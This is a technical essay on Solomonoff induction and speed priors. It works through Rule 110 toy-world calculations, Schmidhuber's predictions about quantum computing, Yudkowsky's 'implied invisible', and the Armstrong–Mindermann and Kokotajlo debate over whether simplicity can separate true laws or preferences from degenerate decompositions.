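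Time penalties of this size reverse the usual preference for simple laws. Suppose a rival theory agrees with quantum mechanics for groups of up to 1,000 entangled particles but makes larger groups behave classically, and that this cut-off adds 200 bits to the program. In a world with a million particles, all entangled, quantum mechanics gets a time penalty of about 1,000,000 bits. The rival's penalty is about 1,200 bits, made up of 1,000 for time and 200 for the cut-off. The prior odds are therefore about 2^998,800 to 1 in favour of the rival. M has no time penalty, so it favours quantum mechanics by 2^200 to 1.

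Experiments with up to 1,000 particles don't change these odds, because the two theories predict the same results. An experiment with 2,000 particles could refute the rival, but a third theory with its cut-off at 3,000 would replace it, with almost the same advantage over quantum mechanics. Someone who used the speed prior would expect quantum mechanics to fail just beyond the largest system tested so far, however often this had turned out to be wrong. The grue-like laws of the previous section also contain a switch, but on an ordinary machine it only makes the program longer. Here the switch also saves computing time, which raises the theory's prior probability by far more than the extra length lowers it.

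A program can also store the outcomes of experiments instead of computing them, which adds about one bit of length per bit of data. If the penalty for a theory's running time exceeds the length of the record, the program that stores the record gets more weight, and S_Kt treats the outcomes as noise, like the digits of π from position 2^10,000 on. This is consistent with the theorems, which cover only sources whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time. Quantum systems may not be among them.

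### Schmidhuber's predictions

Schmidhuber accepted these consequences and presented them as predictions. In *The New AI* he adopts a thesis of the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse, that something like a cellular automaton is computing our universe deterministically. He then assumes that the speed prior, or a less efficient relative of it, determines which history we live in, and he draws four conclusions:

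1. The universe won't get many times older than it is now. The probability that it lasts 2^n times as long as it has so far is at most 2^(−n).
2. Any apparent randomness in physics comes from a fast pseudorandom generator, a short program whose output merely looks random. He suggests re-examining the times at which neutrons decay, and measurements on pairs of entangled particles, for hidden regularities.
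3. Large-scale quantum computation won't work well, because it would need exponentially growing resources.
4. Algorithms that depend on truly random inputs from the environment won't scale well in practice.

The third conclusion is the easiest to test. A quantum computer stores data in entangled particles or circuits, and a large enough one could break widely used codes by factoring numbers that ordinary computers cannot feasibly factor. According to Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (December 2025), theorists had firmly established by late 1996 that a noisy quantum computer can efficiently imitate a perfect one if the noise is not too strong or too strongly correlated. The essay also reports that current devices can perform some tasks beyond the most powerful conventional supercomputers.

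A supercomputer that performs 10^18 operations per second performs about 3 × 10^25, or 2^85, in a year. A speed prior therefore penalizes a theory by at least about 85 bits for time if the theory computes the outcome of a task that such a machine couldn't finish in a year. If the device behaves as quantum mechanics predicts, a few hundred well-chosen measurements can outweigh this penalty. So the experiments already count against theories whose cut-off lies below the size of current devices, but they don't refute Schmidhuber's prediction, which is about large machines.

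In a later lecture, Serious Science's *Speed Prior*, he narrows the prediction. He says that adiabatic machines (which change a quantum system slowly until its state encodes an answer) and machines that simulate other quantum systems may work well, but he expects the universal kind of machine that could break codes to fail. It's hard to see how the prior justifies this exception. If simulating N entangled particles takes 2^N steps on an ordinary computer, then whatever computes our universe has to do that work whether the particles are simulating a molecule or factoring a number.

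The first conclusion comes directly from dividing by running time. If a program produces its history at a steady pace, a history twice as long takes twice as many steps and has half the weight. In the toy world, the chance of ever reaching row 2,000 after seeing row 1,000 would be at most about one half, though nothing in Rule 110 suggests that the world is about to stop. (When we only want to forecast the next bit, we can rescale the probabilities and ignore this.)

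The second conclusion depends on which speed prior we use. A million truly random events would almost certainly produce a string of a million bits that no program much shorter than a million bits can print. Under S_Kt, all such strings together have a probability on the order of one in a million, because S_Kt penalizes the group as a whole only for the time it takes to read and print a million bits. S_Fast penalizes length a second time, which reduces the total to roughly 2^(−1,000,000). S_Fast therefore nearly rules out a world with many random events. S_Kt does not, so someone who used it could learn the decay rate of neutrons and have no particular reason to look for a generator behind the decays.

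Schmidhuber concedes that his claim about randomness is verifiable but not necessarily falsifiable within a time limit fixed in advance. Failing to find a generator never shows that there isn't one. He suggests that the evidence is missing mainly because few people have looked for it.

### Counting time on a quantum machine

One could instead conclude that time should not be measured on an ordinary computer. *Efficient Induction* considers a prior over hypotheses that a small classical circuit can compute. It says the underlying assumption is almost certainly false, because probabilities in the real world are quantum, and recommends replacing "circuit" with "quantum circuit". The essay calls this change much less arbitrary than it seems. A quantum computer can simulate many kinds of quantum system in a number of steps that grows only as a power of N, so the penalty for time shrinks from N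 bits to a multiple of log2 N. For a million particles, log2 N is about 20.

This change corrects the forecasts about quantum computers, but it makes the choice of prior depend on physics. Choosing a quantum machine over a classical one hardly affects program lengths, because a classical computer can simulate a quantum one with a program of fixed length, but it may change running times exponentially. A physicist in 1900 who used a speed prior would have had every reason to choose a classical machine, and would then have assigned quantum mechanics for large systems a negligible probability. Under M, the same physicist could have learned quantum mechanics, with a penalty set only by its program length. *Efficient Induction* tentatively concludes that no further changes of this kind are coming. It also raises the question of what evidence convinced us that Solomonoff's original prior was a good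 idea.

### Parts of the world that nobody observes

Penalizing running time also favors programs that leave out whatever doesn't affect what the observer sees. Suppose an observer in the toy world watches a single cell for 20 rows. Its value in row 20 depends on at most three cells in row 19, five in row 18, and so on back to 39 in row 1. Including the watched cell in row 20, that makes 1 + 3 + 5 + ... + 39 = 400 cells. A program that computes only these does a fifth of the work of one that computes all 20 rows of 100 cells, which reduces its penalty by log2 5, or 2.3 bits.

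| Size of the ring | Rows watched | All cell values | Values that matter to the observer | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cells | 20 | 2,000 | 400 | 2.3 bits |
| 100 cells | 1,000 | 100,000 | 97,500 | 0.04 bits |
| 1,000,000 cells | 20 | 20,000,000 | 400 | 15.6 bits |

(Twenty bits of data are too few to support any law, so we should imagine that the observer already knows Rule 110 from elsewhere.)

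In the ring of 100 cells, the saving almost disappears after long observation, because nearly every cell eventually affects the one we watch. The saving lasts only if part of the world remains unable to affect what we observe. Even then, a truncated model that omits that part does better than the full model only if it saves more bits in running time than it needs for the code that decides what to omit. In the toy world that code may add no length, because the truncated program doesn't have to join the ends of the row into a ring. A rule that worked out which parts of our own universe could still affect us would be longer. If it took 50 bits, it would have to reduce the running time by a factor of 2^50, or about 10^15, just to match the full model.

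The unobserved cells also need starting values. A program for the full ring reads 61 bits of the first row that can't affect what the observer sees in 20 rows. Each such program is 61 bits longer than the truncated one, but there are 2^61 of them, one for every way of filling the extra cells. Under M and S_Kt, their weights are added together, so the extra bits don't reduce the total. Under S_Fast, each extra bit divides a program's weight by four, so the 2^61 programs together have only 2^(−61) of the weight that a single program without the extra bits would have. S_Fast therefore strongly favours a world in which unobserved cells either don't exist or start in some orderly pattern, such as all 0s.

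A truncated program has no values for the rest of the ring, which is different from representing those cells as empty. For the first 50 rows, the same program fits a ring of 100 cells, a ring of a million cells and an endless line. It still contains the rule table, which we could apply to further cells, but we would then be adding something to the model. Other programs do assign values to the unobserved cells, but wrong ones, for example by freezing every cell the observer can't see. As long as the observer has no contact with those cells, all these programs give the same forecasts of what the observer sees.

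If the unobserved region is quantum, the saving can be enormous. Matter that has interacted generally becomes entangled, so on an ordinary computer, including N more particles can multiply the running time by 2^N. A 50-bit rule for leaving them out pays for itself as soon as N is more than about 50. The speed prior would then favour laws that hold wherever somebody is looking and lapse elsewhere, or that replace unobserved matter with cheap averages. (Whether a charge for time also suppresses hypotheses that contain simulators of their own is a question for a later section.)

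### Counting code or counting computation

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in the Implied Invisible* argues that running time should not count at all. He imagines sending a photon towards a void between galaxy clusters. If the expansion of the universe is accelerating, the photon will eventually be unable to affect us again, even in principle. Yudkowsky thinks it would be silly to conclude that it then vanishes. Our laws of physics have no such exception, and adding one would make them longer.

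His general rule is that complexity is the amount of code in a simulation of the world, not the memory or number of cycles it uses. Once the code describes one galaxy, adding a billion more takes no extra code. In support, he recalls reading that people once used Occam's razor to argue against the idea that the Milky Way consists of vast numbers of stars, or that the nebulae are galaxies, because it multiplied entities. Reality has repeatedly turned out to be larger than people thought, so a version of the razor that counted objects would often have been wrong.

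Yudkowsky then distinguishes between two kinds of belief in things we can't observe. The first is belief in the "implied invisible", which follows from general laws that evidence supports. If those laws imply that the photon goes on existing, we should believe it does, as confidently as we believe the laws. Believing without evidence that something destroyed the photon on the way adds a separate claim, which he calls belief in the "additional invisible". The difference can affect decisions. Suppose we could send a spaceship to found a colony so far away that no message could ever return. Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on whether the colonists will exist, which we could never check.

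Schmidhuber makes a very similar argument in the same text as his predictions. Our theory of gravitation implies that apples fall on planets in other galaxies. Nobody can currently verify this, but everybody believes it because a theory with separate laws for those apples would be more complicated. He even praises the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which says that every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of the universe, for gaining simplicity by positing worlds we'll never observe. Yet he doubts large quantum computers because they would need too many resources in "parallel universes". We can't consistently ignore a theory's unobserved worlds when we judge its simplicity and count them against it when we judge its prospects, unless we decide how many bits of code a given amount of computation should count as. The speed prior includes such a conversion,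 which penalizes the many worlds heavily.

The historical argument is weaker against a speed prior than against counting objects. If galaxies obey classical laws and each takes equally long to compute, a speed prior penalizes a hundred billion of them only 37 bits more than one, and a few good photographs provide far more evidence than that. Yudkowsky also makes an exception for starting positions, counting the extra quarks if a model can't predict well without the exact position of every quark. This exception would apply to many of the cases the rule was meant to cover if every particle's position had to be specified, but the sum over the 2^61 programs shows that M doesn't penalize positions that make no difference to the observations.

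A defender of the speed prior can say that code length isn't obviously the right thing to measure. If a process with limited resources produces our observations, long computations are less likely. In his lecture, Schmidhuber compares this with the files on a personal computer, most of which take microseconds to compute, while very few take days. But people who own computers pay for electricity and want results soon, so their files are weak evidence about what, if anything, computes the universe.

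Yudkowsky's spaceship example answers the objection that a belief without consequences for observation isn't worth having. The answer seems good, since people often care about what happens after they can no longer observe it. But the formula M(xy)/M(x) only gives probabilities for what we will observe at home, which doesn't include the colony. To form beliefs about the colony, we have to look inside the programs that fit our observations and decide what they represent.

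If we do look inside them, the answer depends on the prior and on how we measure computation time. Under M, a program that deletes the ship at the horizon needs extra bits for the deletion rule and gains nothing from the computation it saves, so with a 50-bit rule the odds are about 2^50 to 1 that the ship continues to exist. Deletion gains little under S_Kt either, because by then the program has already spent a lot of time computing the ship. If time is measured on an ordinary computer, a program could save much more by never computing the ship's atoms exactly and by leaving out the colony's planet altogether. If time is measured on a quantum computer, most of that saving disappears, and S_Kt and M are again likely to both predict that the colonists arrive.

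## Splitting a history into laws and initial conditions

A program only has to print the record to fit it. To say what would have happened if a cell had been flipped, we also have to know which part of the program is the law and which part is the state it acts on, because we want to change the state but keep the law. Armstrong and Mindermann studied a similar split in people's behaviour and proved that some useless splits are almost as simple as the simplest possible one.

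### Planners and rewards

In their setting, a policy π gives the action a person takes in every possible situation. A reward function R represents what the person wants by assigning a number between −1 and 1 to each situation and action. A planner p represents how the person pursues her aims, including any mistakes she makes, by turning any reward function into a policy. The pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

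A weak chess player's policy gives her move in every position. Most people would say that she wants to win but looks only two moves ahead. The same moves also fit a flawless player who wants to lose in exactly this way. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the complete policy, including her moves in positions she'll never reach, so watching more games can't help the observer choose between these explanations.

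Without further assumptions, any reward function is compatible with any policy. Whatever R we choose, there is a planner that returns π for every reward function, R included. Researchers usually escape "no free lunch" results of this kind by preferring simpler hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore asked whether the pairs with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity include the one we want, and found three degenerate pairs close to the minimum:

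| Pair | Planner | Reward function | The chess player, on this account |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | Indifferent: returns π for every reward function | 0 everywhere | She wants nothing and just plays these moves |
| (p_g, R_π) | Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action that π prescribes, 0 for all others | She wants to play exactly these moves |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action that π prescribes, 0 for all others | She hates exactly these moves and always picks the one she hates most |

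A few simple operations build all three from any compatible pair. Applying the planner to the reward function gives π. From π we can make the planner that always returns π, and adding a reward of zero completes the indifferent pair. We can also turn π into the reward function that pays 1 for following it. Adding the greedy planner, which only has to compare the available actions, completes the greedy pair, and negating both parts gives the anti-greedy one. (The negative of a planner, −p, is defined by −p(R) = p(−R), so the two minus signs cancel.)

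Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language c-reasonable if none of these constructions raises the complexity of a pair by more than c bits. The theorem follows because all three degenerate pairs can be built from the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is, so each lies within c bits of the minimum. By the same reasoning, (−p, −R) lies within c bits of (p, R) for every pair, so we can't use simplicity to determine whether the chess player wants to win or to lose. The choice of language matters here too, since the theorem is false in a language that encodes the intended pair as a single symbol and makes every other pair extremely long.

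This covers only half of what Armstrong and Mindermann need, because the intended pair might be near the minimum along with the degenerate ones. They conjecture that it isn't, and give informal arguments for this. Most of the later dispute was about those arguments.

### Whether computation time separates the pairs

Some of the degenerate pairs look wasteful. The greedy planner has to evaluate the reward of every legal move before choosing one, and each evaluation requires running the whole policy. If a position has 30 legal moves, the greedy pair takes about 30 times as long as the policy.

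In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two complexity measures that include running time: Levin's Kt, which adds its logarithm, and KT, which adds the running time itself. The indifferent planner does not use its reward function, so it takes hardly longer to run than the policy, and neither measure penalizes it. For the greedy pair, Armstrong and Mindermann give the planner the reward function's source code. A modified planner checks whether the code has the form "run π and return 1 if the action matches". If so, it runs π once and takes the resulting action. This removes the factor of 30 but makes the program slightly longer.

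They only sketch the proof, and the part about the greedy and anti-greedy pairs requires the extra assumption about source code. For Kt the trick is hardly necessary, since a factor of 30 adds only 5 bits. They also say that no form of simplicity seems sufficient, but that is a guess about measures they haven't examined.

### From planners to laws

To apply the argument to physics, Kokotajlo put the law in the place of the planner and the initial condition in the place of the reward function. A law D and an initial condition I form a decomposition if D applied to I gives the history, which we can call H. He then described two degenerate decompositions:

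- In the first, the initial condition is empty, and the law prints H whatever the initial condition is. We can call this the printing law.
- In the second, the initial condition is the whole of H, and the law leaves it as it is. We can call this the idle law.

His example of the danger was a scientific machine that has to work out whether anyone would have launched nuclear weapons if somebody had posted the launch codes on the internet. With the printing law, changing the initial condition changes nothing, so the machine would conclude that posting the codes would have been harmless.

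Both pairs can be short, because each can contain the shortest program for H instead of H written out in full. The proof follows Armstrong and Mindermann's. Applying a law to its initial condition yields H, so no decomposition can be shorter than K(H) by more than the length of the instruction "apply the law". The pairs containing the printing law and the idle law are each longer than K(H) by at most a short instruction. Both are therefore within a constant of the minimum length, and the constant doesn't depend on the length of the history.

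We can add a third degenerate decomposition, which wasn't part of the debate. The law is the universal machine, and the initial condition is the shortest program for H. Applying the law means running the program, which prints H. This pair is also only a short instruction longer than K(H).

*Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) credits Alan Turing with observing that the distinction between program and data isn't fundamental. *Meaningful Information* proves a related result about two-part descriptions of a string, which consist of a model that captures the string's regularities and data that single out the string. If one of the permitted models is universal, it can replace every other model, and all the information moves into the data. The shortest adequate model then has the same negligible length for every string, however structured the string is. Similarly, a universal machine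 fits every computable history as its law, so we learn nothing specific to our own history by taking the machine as its law.

### The four pairs in the toy world

In the automaton example, the true pair is Rule 110 with its code (208 bits) and the first row (100 bits). For the other pairs, suppose that the instructions "print this whatever the initial condition is", "return the initial condition unchanged" and "run the initial condition as a program" take 10 bits each, and that running a program through the universal machine makes it ten times slower.

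| Decomposition | Law | Initial condition | Total length | Length plus log2 of running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True pair | 208 bits | 100 bits | 308 bits | 325 bits |
| Printing law | 318 bits | empty | 318 bits | 335 bits |
| Idle law | 10 bits | 308 bits (a program for all 1,000 rows) | 318 bits | 336 bits |
| Universal machine | 10 bits | 308 bits (the shortest program) | 318 bits | 338 bits |

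A logarithmic time penalty changes the gaps by at most 3 bits, because all four pairs perform the same 100,000 cell updates. The idle law adds 1 bit because it then copies the result once more, which doubles the time, and the slow interpreter adds 3. A longer run would raise all four figures in the last column equally, so the gaps wouldn't change. Under Schmidhuber's S_Fast, which penalizes length twice, a 10-bit gap in length becomes 20 bits, but it still doesn't grow as the record gets longer. KT would penalize the slow interpreter heavily, but the printing law takes hardly any extra steps, so even KT puts it only about a dozen bits behind the true pair.

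The answers to what-if questions differ much more than the lengths do. Suppose one cell of the first row had been different, or somebody had flipped cell 50 of row 500.

| Decomposition | One cell of the first row changed | Cell 50 of row 500 flipped |
|---|---|---|
| True pair | The change spreads by at most one cell per row on each side | The change spreads in the same way from row 500 on |
| Printing law | The recorded history, including the old first row | Rows 501 to 1,000 as recorded |
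| Idle law | Only that one cell of the history differs | Only that one cell of the history differs |
| Universal machine | Depends on which bits of the program we change | No bit of the initial condition stands for this cell |

Only the true pair lets a change reach later rows while limiting its spread to one cell per row on each side. In the ring of eight cells from the first section, after the flip in row 1, Rule 110 gives 01100001 for row 3. The printing law and the idle law both give the recorded row, 01111101, which is wrong in three of the eight cells.

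One could object that the printing law isn't really a law, since it doesn't take one row to the next. To meet this objection, the law can take a row and its number, ignore the row, and return the next row of the recorded history. If it recomputes everything from the first row each time, it performs about 50 million cell updates instead of 100,000, which adds 9 bits to the time penalty. Flipping a cell in row 500 still has no effect on row 501.

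The universal machine behaves less predictably. Its initial condition is a 308-bit program, with 100 bits for the first row, 8 for the rule table and 200 for the code. Changing one of the 100 bits gives the correct history for a different first row. Changing the table entry for the pattern 000 turns Rule 110 into Rule 111. In a random row, about one cell in eight has that pattern, so about a dozen cells around the ring would change in the next row. Changing a bit of the code could produce almost any output, or none. Someone who knew what each bit was for could use this pair to get the right answers about the first row, but they would already know the true decomposition.

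Three of the four pairs differ only in where we cut the shortest program. If we put the code and the table before the first row, cutting after bit 208 gives the true pair. Cutting at the end puts everything into the law, which gives the printing law. Cutting at the beginning puts everything into the initial condition, which gives the universal machine. The idle law also puts everything into the initial condition, but with the program already run.

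We could cut the history in many other places. For example, we could store the first 50 cells of the first row in the law and leave the other 50 as the initial condition. This pair also takes about 308 bits. It gives correct answers when we change any of the last 50 cells, but doesn't let us change the first 50. Armstrong made a similar point about preferences. He wrote that two extra bits of information would rule out the three standard degenerate pairs of planner and reward function, but nearly degenerate pairs would then take their place. To exclude those as well, we would have to more or less specify the right pair by hand. Some people had suggested to him and Mindermann that a planner and its reward function should be about equally complex. They replied that this would exclude their three pairs but still allow others, which divide the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion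 we like.

A very short record causes a different kind of failure. Three rows take 300 bits, so a program that stores them needs about 310 bits, while the program with Rule 110 needs 308. The program with the law is clearly shorter only from the fourth row on. One participant in the debate made this objection to Kokotajlo using a list of factorials, which has to be long before the rule for computing it is shorter than the list.

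### The Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis

Kokotajlo didn't think the degenerate pairs showed that Occam's razor was useless. He proposed that the intended pair happens to be the simplest way to generate the policy, and called this the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. In physics, the equivalent hypothesis is that the shortest way to generate the history uses the true law and the true initial condition. If so, a short description of the printing law has to contain Rule 110 and the first row, plus the instruction that combines them into one law, so a search through the pairs from shortest to longest would find the true pair first. He pointed out that his hypothesis is compatible with everything Armstrong and Mindermann had proved.

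In the toy world, the true pair is 10 bits shorter than each of the three degenerate ones, which gives it about 1,000 times the weight of any of them, but this 10-bit difference was an assumption about the machine. On a machine whose programs normally have no input, the printing law would need no extra instruction, while the true pair would need a few bits to pass the first row to the law. The constants in the proof allow either kind of pair to be shorter, so the claim that the degenerate pairs are "slightly longer" is an intuition about ordinary programming languages. The intuition is reasonable, but Occam's razor would then depend on the feature of the machine that the convergence theorems allow us to neglect.

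More data won't change the relative weights of the four pairs, because they all print the same history. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* illustrates this with a theory in which tiny invisible angels push all particles around just as general relativity predicts. The angels make this theory less probable than general relativity from the start, and the ratio never changes. The essay concludes that this hardly matters in physics, since we could use either theory for predictions. That's correct for forecasts, but for counterfactuals it depends on what the angels would do in other circumstances. If they would follow Einstein's equations whatever happened, the theory would give the same answers as general relativity, but if they only follow a script of the actual history, it has the same problem as the printing law.

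Armstrong and Mindermann had given three reasons to think that the intended pair is far from the shortest. First, human irrationality is complicated. In a study of anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A complete planner has to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, between people, and even with the order of the questions, so a reasonable pair must contain many choices that the policy doesn't settle. Third, people have looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to preferences for a very long time and haven't found one.

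Kokotajlo answered each argument by comparing it with physics. The laws of physics may take at least a page of code, but the length of the true laws and initial conditions matters only in comparison with the shortest description of the history. They could be complicated and still be that description. He granted that the intended pair contains more information than the policy, but so does every way of generating a policy, because it also specifies how the policy is generated. Physicists haven't found a complete theory either, yet few people conclude that they couldn't find one in principle using Occam's razor.

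Armstrong's reply made the argument about information more precise. From the intended planner and reward function, we can compute how far the person's behaviour falls short of the best possible behaviour in each situation, which he called the bias function. This function is zero everywhere for two of the degenerate pairs and has the same value at every step for the third, but it is large and irregular for the intended pair. A program that yields both the policy and the bias function must be longer than one that yields only the policy, unless there is a simple way to compute the bias function from the policy. He compared this with compressed files, where a file that unpacks into two largely unrelated pictures has to be larger than one that unpacks into only the first picture.

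A standard theorem about Kolmogorov complexity shows what they disagree about. Because we can compute π from p and R, we have, up to a constant,

K(p, R) = K(π) + K(p, R given the shortest program for π).

The last term is the number of bits that we must add to the shortest program for the policy to obtain the intended pair. Kokotajlo's hypothesis requires this number to be small, while Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture requires it to be large. Kokotajlo complained that Armstrong begged the question by assuming that the bias function adds many bits. Armstrong conceded that a simple derivation might exist, but took the fact that nobody has found one as evidence against it. Neither side has a proof. The evidence on variable judgements makes Armstrong's position seem more plausible to me in the case of people, but failure to find a short program is weak evidence that none exists.

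In the toy world, the corresponding number is about 8 bits, because given the 308-bit program, we only have to specify where to cut it, and there are 309 possible places, counting both ends. The true pair is therefore close to the minimum, as Kokotajlo's hypothesis requires. But about 8 bits are enough to specify any other cut as well, and we can't use the program's length to choose between them.

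Kokotajlo himself suspected, for other reasons, that a pure preference for short programs would eventually fail, and thought that something like a speed prior might do better. Armstrong replied that the standard argument applies to speed priors too. The figures for the toy world support Armstrong for these particular pairs.

### Whether physics has a natural split

Armstrong also doubted the comparison with physics. Every physical theory he knew of clearly separates laws from initial conditions, whereas dividing a person into a planner and a reward function is a stance we choose to take. Manin (2013) argues in *Kolmogorov complexity as a hidden factor of scientific discourse* that basic scientific theories, from Ptolemy's epicycles to the Standard Model of particle physics, split into laws of fairly small complexity, measured by program length, and initial and boundary conditions of indefinitely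 large complexity. A toy world with a million cells would fit this description, with about 208 bits of law and a million bits of initial conditions.

However, the people who wrote these theories already wanted laws that they could apply to many different situations, so the division in a textbook doesn't show that the shortest program for our history has a corresponding one. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) likens laws to a simple program and initial conditions to data that we don't know how to compress. On this view, the boundary moves as science advances, because a better theory can explain a previously unexplained starting value. This view doesn't help us divide the shortest program into laws and initial conditions, since no part of that program can be compressed much. The 8 bits of the rule table are as incompressible as the 100 bits of the first row.

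*Excess Baggage* goes further and says that the laws of physics are properties of our collective data and don't exist independently of that data. It treats laws of dynamics and laws of initial conditions as two parts of a compressed description of all observations. If that's right, it's harder to say what, apart from our purposes, makes one split of the description true and another degenerate. Others have looked for a test that the true split would pass. For instance, *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics* (2015) proposes that the initial state and the law should share no information, a criterion that a later section examines.

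Armstrong also replied that physicists don't need the split in the way that someone trying to satisfy a person's preferences does. Physicists are trying to predict what happens, which corresponds to learning the policy. With unlimited data and computing power they would be finished, but someone who knew a person's whole policy would still have to decide what that person wants. Kokotajlo answered that physicists also want to know what would have happened, and would still look for laws if they already knew the result of every experiment anyone will ever perform.

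They meant different things by complete knowledge. A policy covers every situation, including those that never arise, whereas a history covers only what happened. Armstrong explicitly included counterfactual observations in the physicists' data. Someone who knew how the ring would continue from every possible row would know everything that Rule 110 implies, and the printing law would no longer fit. But the weak chess player's complete policy is consistent with both a wish to win and a wish to lose. So the ambiguity about preferences remains even with complete data of this kind, while the ambiguity about laws arises because we see only one history. Kokotajlo's comparison shows that a simplicity prior faces a similar problem in both cases, but not that the same remedy would work for both.

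The inverted pairs differ in a similar way. Kokotajlo argued that if Occam's razor can't separate (p, R) from (−p, −R), then it can't separate any theory from a version that contains a double negation, and would be useless everywhere. Armstrong replied that the razor works in other fields, so preferences must be different. The toy world suggests why. If we swap 0 and 1 in every cell, Rule 110 becomes Rule 137, whose table also takes 8 bits. A law that runs Rule 137 from the inverted first row and prints the opposite of every cell gives the same history, but takes a few more bits. It also gives the same results as Rule 110 when we flip a cell, so we lose nothing by choosing it. But someone who wants to help the chess player uses the reward function without the planner, so getting its sign right matters a great deal.

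### Laws that hold for every state

Shah made one exception to his doubt about laws chosen only for their length and fit to the data. If such a law did answer counterfactual questions correctly, he would expect that to be because physics really works by some simple law that applies whatever state the world is in. But he would be astonished if people really had a reward function in their heads that drove their behaviour.

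Another participant gave a reason to take this exception seriously. A law takes events to later events, so a single history contains many examples of its inputs and outputs. A planner takes a reward function to a whole policy, and we see only one policy and never the reward function. In the toy world, the history contains 99,900 applications of the rule table, and each of the eight patterns normally appears thousands of times. If we already knew that the same table applied to every cell in every row, we could usually work out all eight entries from a few rows and then answer any question about a flipped cell.

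But neither prior contains that assumption. Both give more weight to a program that reuses the table, because reuse makes the program shorter, but the printing law reuses the table internally in the same way. The printing law doesn't connect the table to a row that somebody has changed, and the recorded history contains no test of that connection. Shah's exception is therefore a claim about the world that would have to be added to the prior, and he thought it more credible for physics than for people. More generally, he doubted that the shortest pair would be the right one because so many pairs have about the same length.

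## Why equally good forecasts can disagree about what-if questions

The Solomonoff prior averages over every program that fits the record, so it may handle what-if questions better than any single program would. To test this, let's assume we already know how to split each program into a law and a state, so that every program answers every what-if question. The mixture's answer is then the weighted average of the programs' answers.

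Any two hypotheses that make the same predictions about every observation keep their prior odds however much data comes in, as the four pairs in the last section did. This doesn't make the forecasts worse, but if the two hypotheses disagree about a what-if question, the mixture's answer will always depend on those prior odds.

### An exception that nothing triggers

In the debate with Armstrong, Kokotajlo mentioned a law of physics with a strange clause that creates infinite energy, but only in a rare interaction that never occurs. For a small version in the toy world, suppose the law is Rule 110, except that if the pattern 01010 appears in any row after the first, every cell in the next row becomes 0.

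Rule 110 never produces 01010. The middle 0 could only come from 000, 100 or 111 in the row before. With 000, the cell to its left would also be 0. With 111, the cell to its left can be 1 only if the leftmost cell of the pattern is also 1. With 100, the same is true of the cell to its right and the rightmost cell. So the exception never applies while the ring runs undisturbed, whatever the first row was.

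An intervention can easily trigger the exception. If row 500 contains 01110 and somebody flips the middle cell, the pattern becomes 01010. Under plain Rule 110, row 501 would differ from the recorded row in one cell. Under the law with the exception, row 501 and every later row would be all 0s.

If the exception adds 20 bits to the program, the plain law starts with odds of 2^20 to 1, or about a million to one. The odds are the same after a billion rows, or after a billion separate runs with new first rows. But row 1,001 refutes the grue-like law that switches tables after row 1,000.

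The speed priors give slightly different odds, but those don't change either. Checking each row for the pattern might double the work, which costs 1 more bit under S_Kt. S_Fast penalises length twice, so the odds there are about a trillion to one. (An exception that never applies can't save any computing time. The cut-off on entanglement in the section on speed priors could, because it applied to matter that existed but that nobody had measured.)

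At odds of a million to one, the mixture gives very high probability to plain Rule 110's answer about the flipped cell. That answer is right if the world runs on plain Rule 110, but the mixture would give it the same probability if the world had the exception, and then the answer would be wrong.

Exceptions of this kind do occur. Until Heike Kamerlingh Onnes liquefied helium in 1908, nobody could cool mercury to 4 kelvin, and existing measurements gave no sign that its electrical resistance would suddenly vanish there. In 1911 he found that it did. Quantum mechanics now explains this without a special clause, but to someone with only the records of 1900, the correct law of resistance would have looked like a simple law with an arbitrary exception.

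### Counting the rivals

Shah doubted more generally that the simplest decomposition would be the correct one. If N decompositions all look about as complex as the correct one, the chance that the correct one is the simplest is about 1/N, which is close to zero when N is large. He allowed that simplicity and correctness might not be independent. For the laws of physics, he found this reply appealing if the data were unlimited, but not if they were finite.

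Kokotajlo answered that two theories can be similar in complexity without being equally complex. If T* is a theory T with some unobtrusive twist, a search through theories from shortest to longest will find T first, because T* contains T.

In a mixture, a thousand twisted laws that are each 20 bits longer than T have about 0.1 per cent of T's weight between them. If they were only 10 bits longer, they would have about as much weight as T. A large number of rivals can therefore make up for their extra length, but only to a limited extent. Suppose a program needs a 10-bit marker to show that a description of a twist follows. The weights of the descriptions are the probabilities of different outcomes of the same coin tosses, so they add up to at most 1. This means all the twisted laws together have at most about a thousandth of T's weight, even though there are infinitely many of them. Most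 of them also don't affect the answer to a given what-if question, because the change we ask about doesn't trigger them.

So Kokotajlo is right about twists. Shah's figure of 1/N would be correct if the decompositions were equally likely, but neither prior weights them equally.

The choice of universal machine weakens this reply a little, because plain Rule 110 would be the longer law on a machine with the 01010 exception built in. But no machine can give a high weight to most of the twists, since the weights add up to at most 1.

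The reply also covers only rivals that contain the true law. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) studies families of models in which the rivals don't contain it. One such family is like a hundred lamps that are always all on or all off. A coin toss controls one lamp, and every other lamp copies another, with each chain of copying leading back to the lamp the coin controls. There are 100^99, or 10^198, ways to wire the lamps, and they all produce the same observations. But if somebody forces one lamp off, the lamps downstream of it go off too, while the rest still follow the coin. The results of such interventions reveal the whole wiring.

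Picking out one of 10^198 wirings takes about 658 bits. Up to a constant, all but about one wiring in a thousand need at least 648 bits. The observations take only a few bits to describe, and a longer record of them adds no information about the wiring. In a second family, with 101 variables, the missing information is as much as 2,500 bits. Emadi proves that if all the wirings in that family are equally likely, no method that uses only observations can work out the results of the interventions with a probability above 2^(−2,500).

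The Solomonoff prior gives far more weight to the few simple wirings than to the others. One simple wiring is the one in which every lamp copies the main lamp directly. The mixture would answer what-if questions well if an electrician had wired the lamps that way, but it would almost certainly give high probability to wrong answers if she had wired them at random. Shah's argument is sound in the random case, because the true wiring is then one of an enormous number of about equally complex wirings, and the simplest wiring is not among them.

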